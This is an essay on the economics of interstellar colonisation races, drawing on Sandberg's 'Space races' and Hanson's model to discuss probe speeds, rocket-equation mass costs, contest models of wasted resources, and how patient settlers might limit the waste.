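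A payload's kinetic energy increases without limit as its speed approaches that of light. This growth is not exponential, because an exponential function of speed would still be finite at the speed of light. Close to light speed, the energy is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the gap between the payload's speed and the speed of light, so cutting that gap to a tenth multiplies the energy by about 3.2.

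An exponential does appear in the rocket equation, because a rocket has to carry the fuel for the later part of its burn through the earlier part. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the mass a probe needs at launch in order to stop at its destination. If u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, each unit of payload requires a total mass of

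e^((c/u) × tanh⁻¹(v/c))

The exponent contains the inverse hyperbolic tangent of v/c, which grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light. For a fusion rocket, Sandberg takes u to be 0.119c. The formula then gives about 100 units of mass per unit of payload at half the speed of light, 4.6 billion at 99 percent and 74 trillion at 99.9 percent. For the ideal rocket in the table, u equals c and the exponential largely cancels the inverse hyperbolic tangent, so the factors are only 14 and 45 at the two higher speeds. The resources needed for a fast expansion therefore depend heavily on how probes brake. Some might brake without rockets, using a magnetic sail or, on very long journeys, the expansion of the universe.

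With ideal braking, sending one tonne at 99.9 percent of light speed uses up 1,000 tonnes of matter, including the energy for the launch. Sandberg assumes about ten billion target stars in the galaxy. Sending a tonne to each would take 10¹⁶ kilograms, roughly the mass of an asteroid 20 kilometres across and a tiny fraction of the Sun's mass. Probes could therefore travel at this speed and use up relatively little matter, as long as a few per star are enough.

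### Fewer generations

Sandberg's main change to Hanson's model is to lengthen the journeys. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to favour speed. If a civilisation can instead send probes directly to distant galaxies, and from there to the stars inside them, colonisation takes only a few generations.

Rivals may still want to collect more fuel first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger of two groups sends probes to a target 200 light years away at 83 percent of light speed, and they arrive after 240 years. The weaker group could reach only 55 percent with its current resources. If it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for the long journey, it can arrive after 214 years. The journey itself takes at least 200 years, which leaves at most 14 for collecting fuel. At the resource density Sandberg assumes, the group could reach the equivalent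 of about eight solar systems in that time, out of about 134,000 within 200 light years. The stronger group could have done the same and stayed ahead. If new systems took decades to exploit, the detour would not be worthwhile.

In Sandberg's analysis, the race burns only a small amount of resources in total because useful speed has a limit. Interstellar gas heats a fast probe, and dust can destroy it. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster. Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources.

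### Racing at the speed limit

A race for an empty system resembles an all-pay auction, so without a speed limit two equal rivals would together use up, on average, as much as the system is worth. A speed limit in effect caps their bids. Suppose the system is worth 100 units of resources and reaching top speed takes 1. Each rival then uses 1 unit and wins half the time, so together they use up 2 percent of the prize. A rival that used less would always lose, and using more would not make it any faster.

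But rivals whose probes already travel at the speed limit can still send more of them. If all probes are equally fast and arrival times vary by chance, each probe is equally likely to arrive first. A group's chance of winning a star is then its share of the probes sent there, as in Tullock's contest with m = 1. Sandberg calls such probes lottery tickets and accepts that they could in principle use up any amount of resources.

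Suppose two groups each own matter worth 50 and compete for unclaimed matter worth 100. Each uses up 25, as in the simplest contest, so together they lose half of what they own and a quarter of all the matter. Each ends up with 75. If they then race for a new prize worth 150, each again uses up half of what it owns. As with arms in the basic guns-versus-butter model, growth does not reduce the fraction wasted.

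This calculation assumes that the groups can turn any amount of matter into probes before they launch. In practice, collecting energy takes time, and delay reduces a group's lead. Over 1,000 light years, a probe at 99.9 percent of light speed arrives first only if it leaves less than about nine years after one at 99 percent. In nine years, the Sun radiates energy equal to less than a trillionth of its mass. Even if settlers used all the light of a star like the Sun for 100,000 years, about as long as light takes to cross the galaxy, they would consume less than a hundred-millionth of the star's mass.

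If settlers must rely on starlight, they can burn only a tiny share of the galaxy's matter before the race ends. They could burn far more if they could quickly turn matter directly into energy, as Sandberg assumes a mature civilisation could. A large loss therefore requires both rapid conversion and a contest in which extra probes keep improving the odds of winning, and nobody has shown that both conditions would hold.

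### Settlers who wait

Another objection to Hanson's model is that, although selection at the frontier favours speed, settlers who care about something else can also travel fast. Suppose one civilisation wants only to expand, while another wants to fill its systems with people living good lives. The second can expand as the first does until it has reached the most distant systems, and only then start using resources for its own purposes.

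The extra instructions would add very little to a probe's load. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after a journey of ten billion light years. Chance differences between journeys would probably matter more. Settlers would also have to keep the original aim over many generations of copying, but digital instructions can be checked against spare copies, so they need not mutate as genes do.

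The universe's accelerating expansion helps the patient settlers because it puts everything beyond about 15 billion light years out of reach. The slightest difference in speed would eventually decide who got almost everything in an endless universe, but this boundary ends the race. Settlers have no reason to burn the last systems they reach, since they can't reach any empty ones beyond them.

Most of the resources are near that boundary, since half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer 21 percent of its radius. If settlers burned everything in the inner half of the distance and nothing beyond it, they would lose only an eighth of the total. This argument accepts the pressure for speed that Hanson describes, but drops the assumption that colonists who fall behind the frontier keep the preferences of those on it. The share burned then depends on how early colonists can stop racing.

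A race is harder to stop when one rival values expansion for its own sake. Two civilisations that want resources for later use would both gain from an agreement to burn less, even if one wants happy people and the other wants monuments. But a civilisation that wants only speed would gain nothing from slowing down. A rival that wants to save resources would have to match its speed for as long as going faster gained more resources than it burned, and then protect what it had saved.

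Sandberg assumes that settlers could protect a system they had claimed, because they could destroy its resources before an invader took them, leaving the invader with a loss. But this threat would not deter an invader that only wanted to deny the system to its owner. If attack were easy, settlers might have to spend heavily on defence long after the race for empty systems had ended.

Settlers could also lose much of the prize by using it too early. Sandberg argues that resources will be worth far more in the distant future, and that using them too soon could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. An owner who fears losing a system later might use it at once anyway, even if the race itself had consumed very little. Sandberg therefore thinks that civilisations need good ground rules before they spread out, since they will be unable to enforce coordination once they lose contact.
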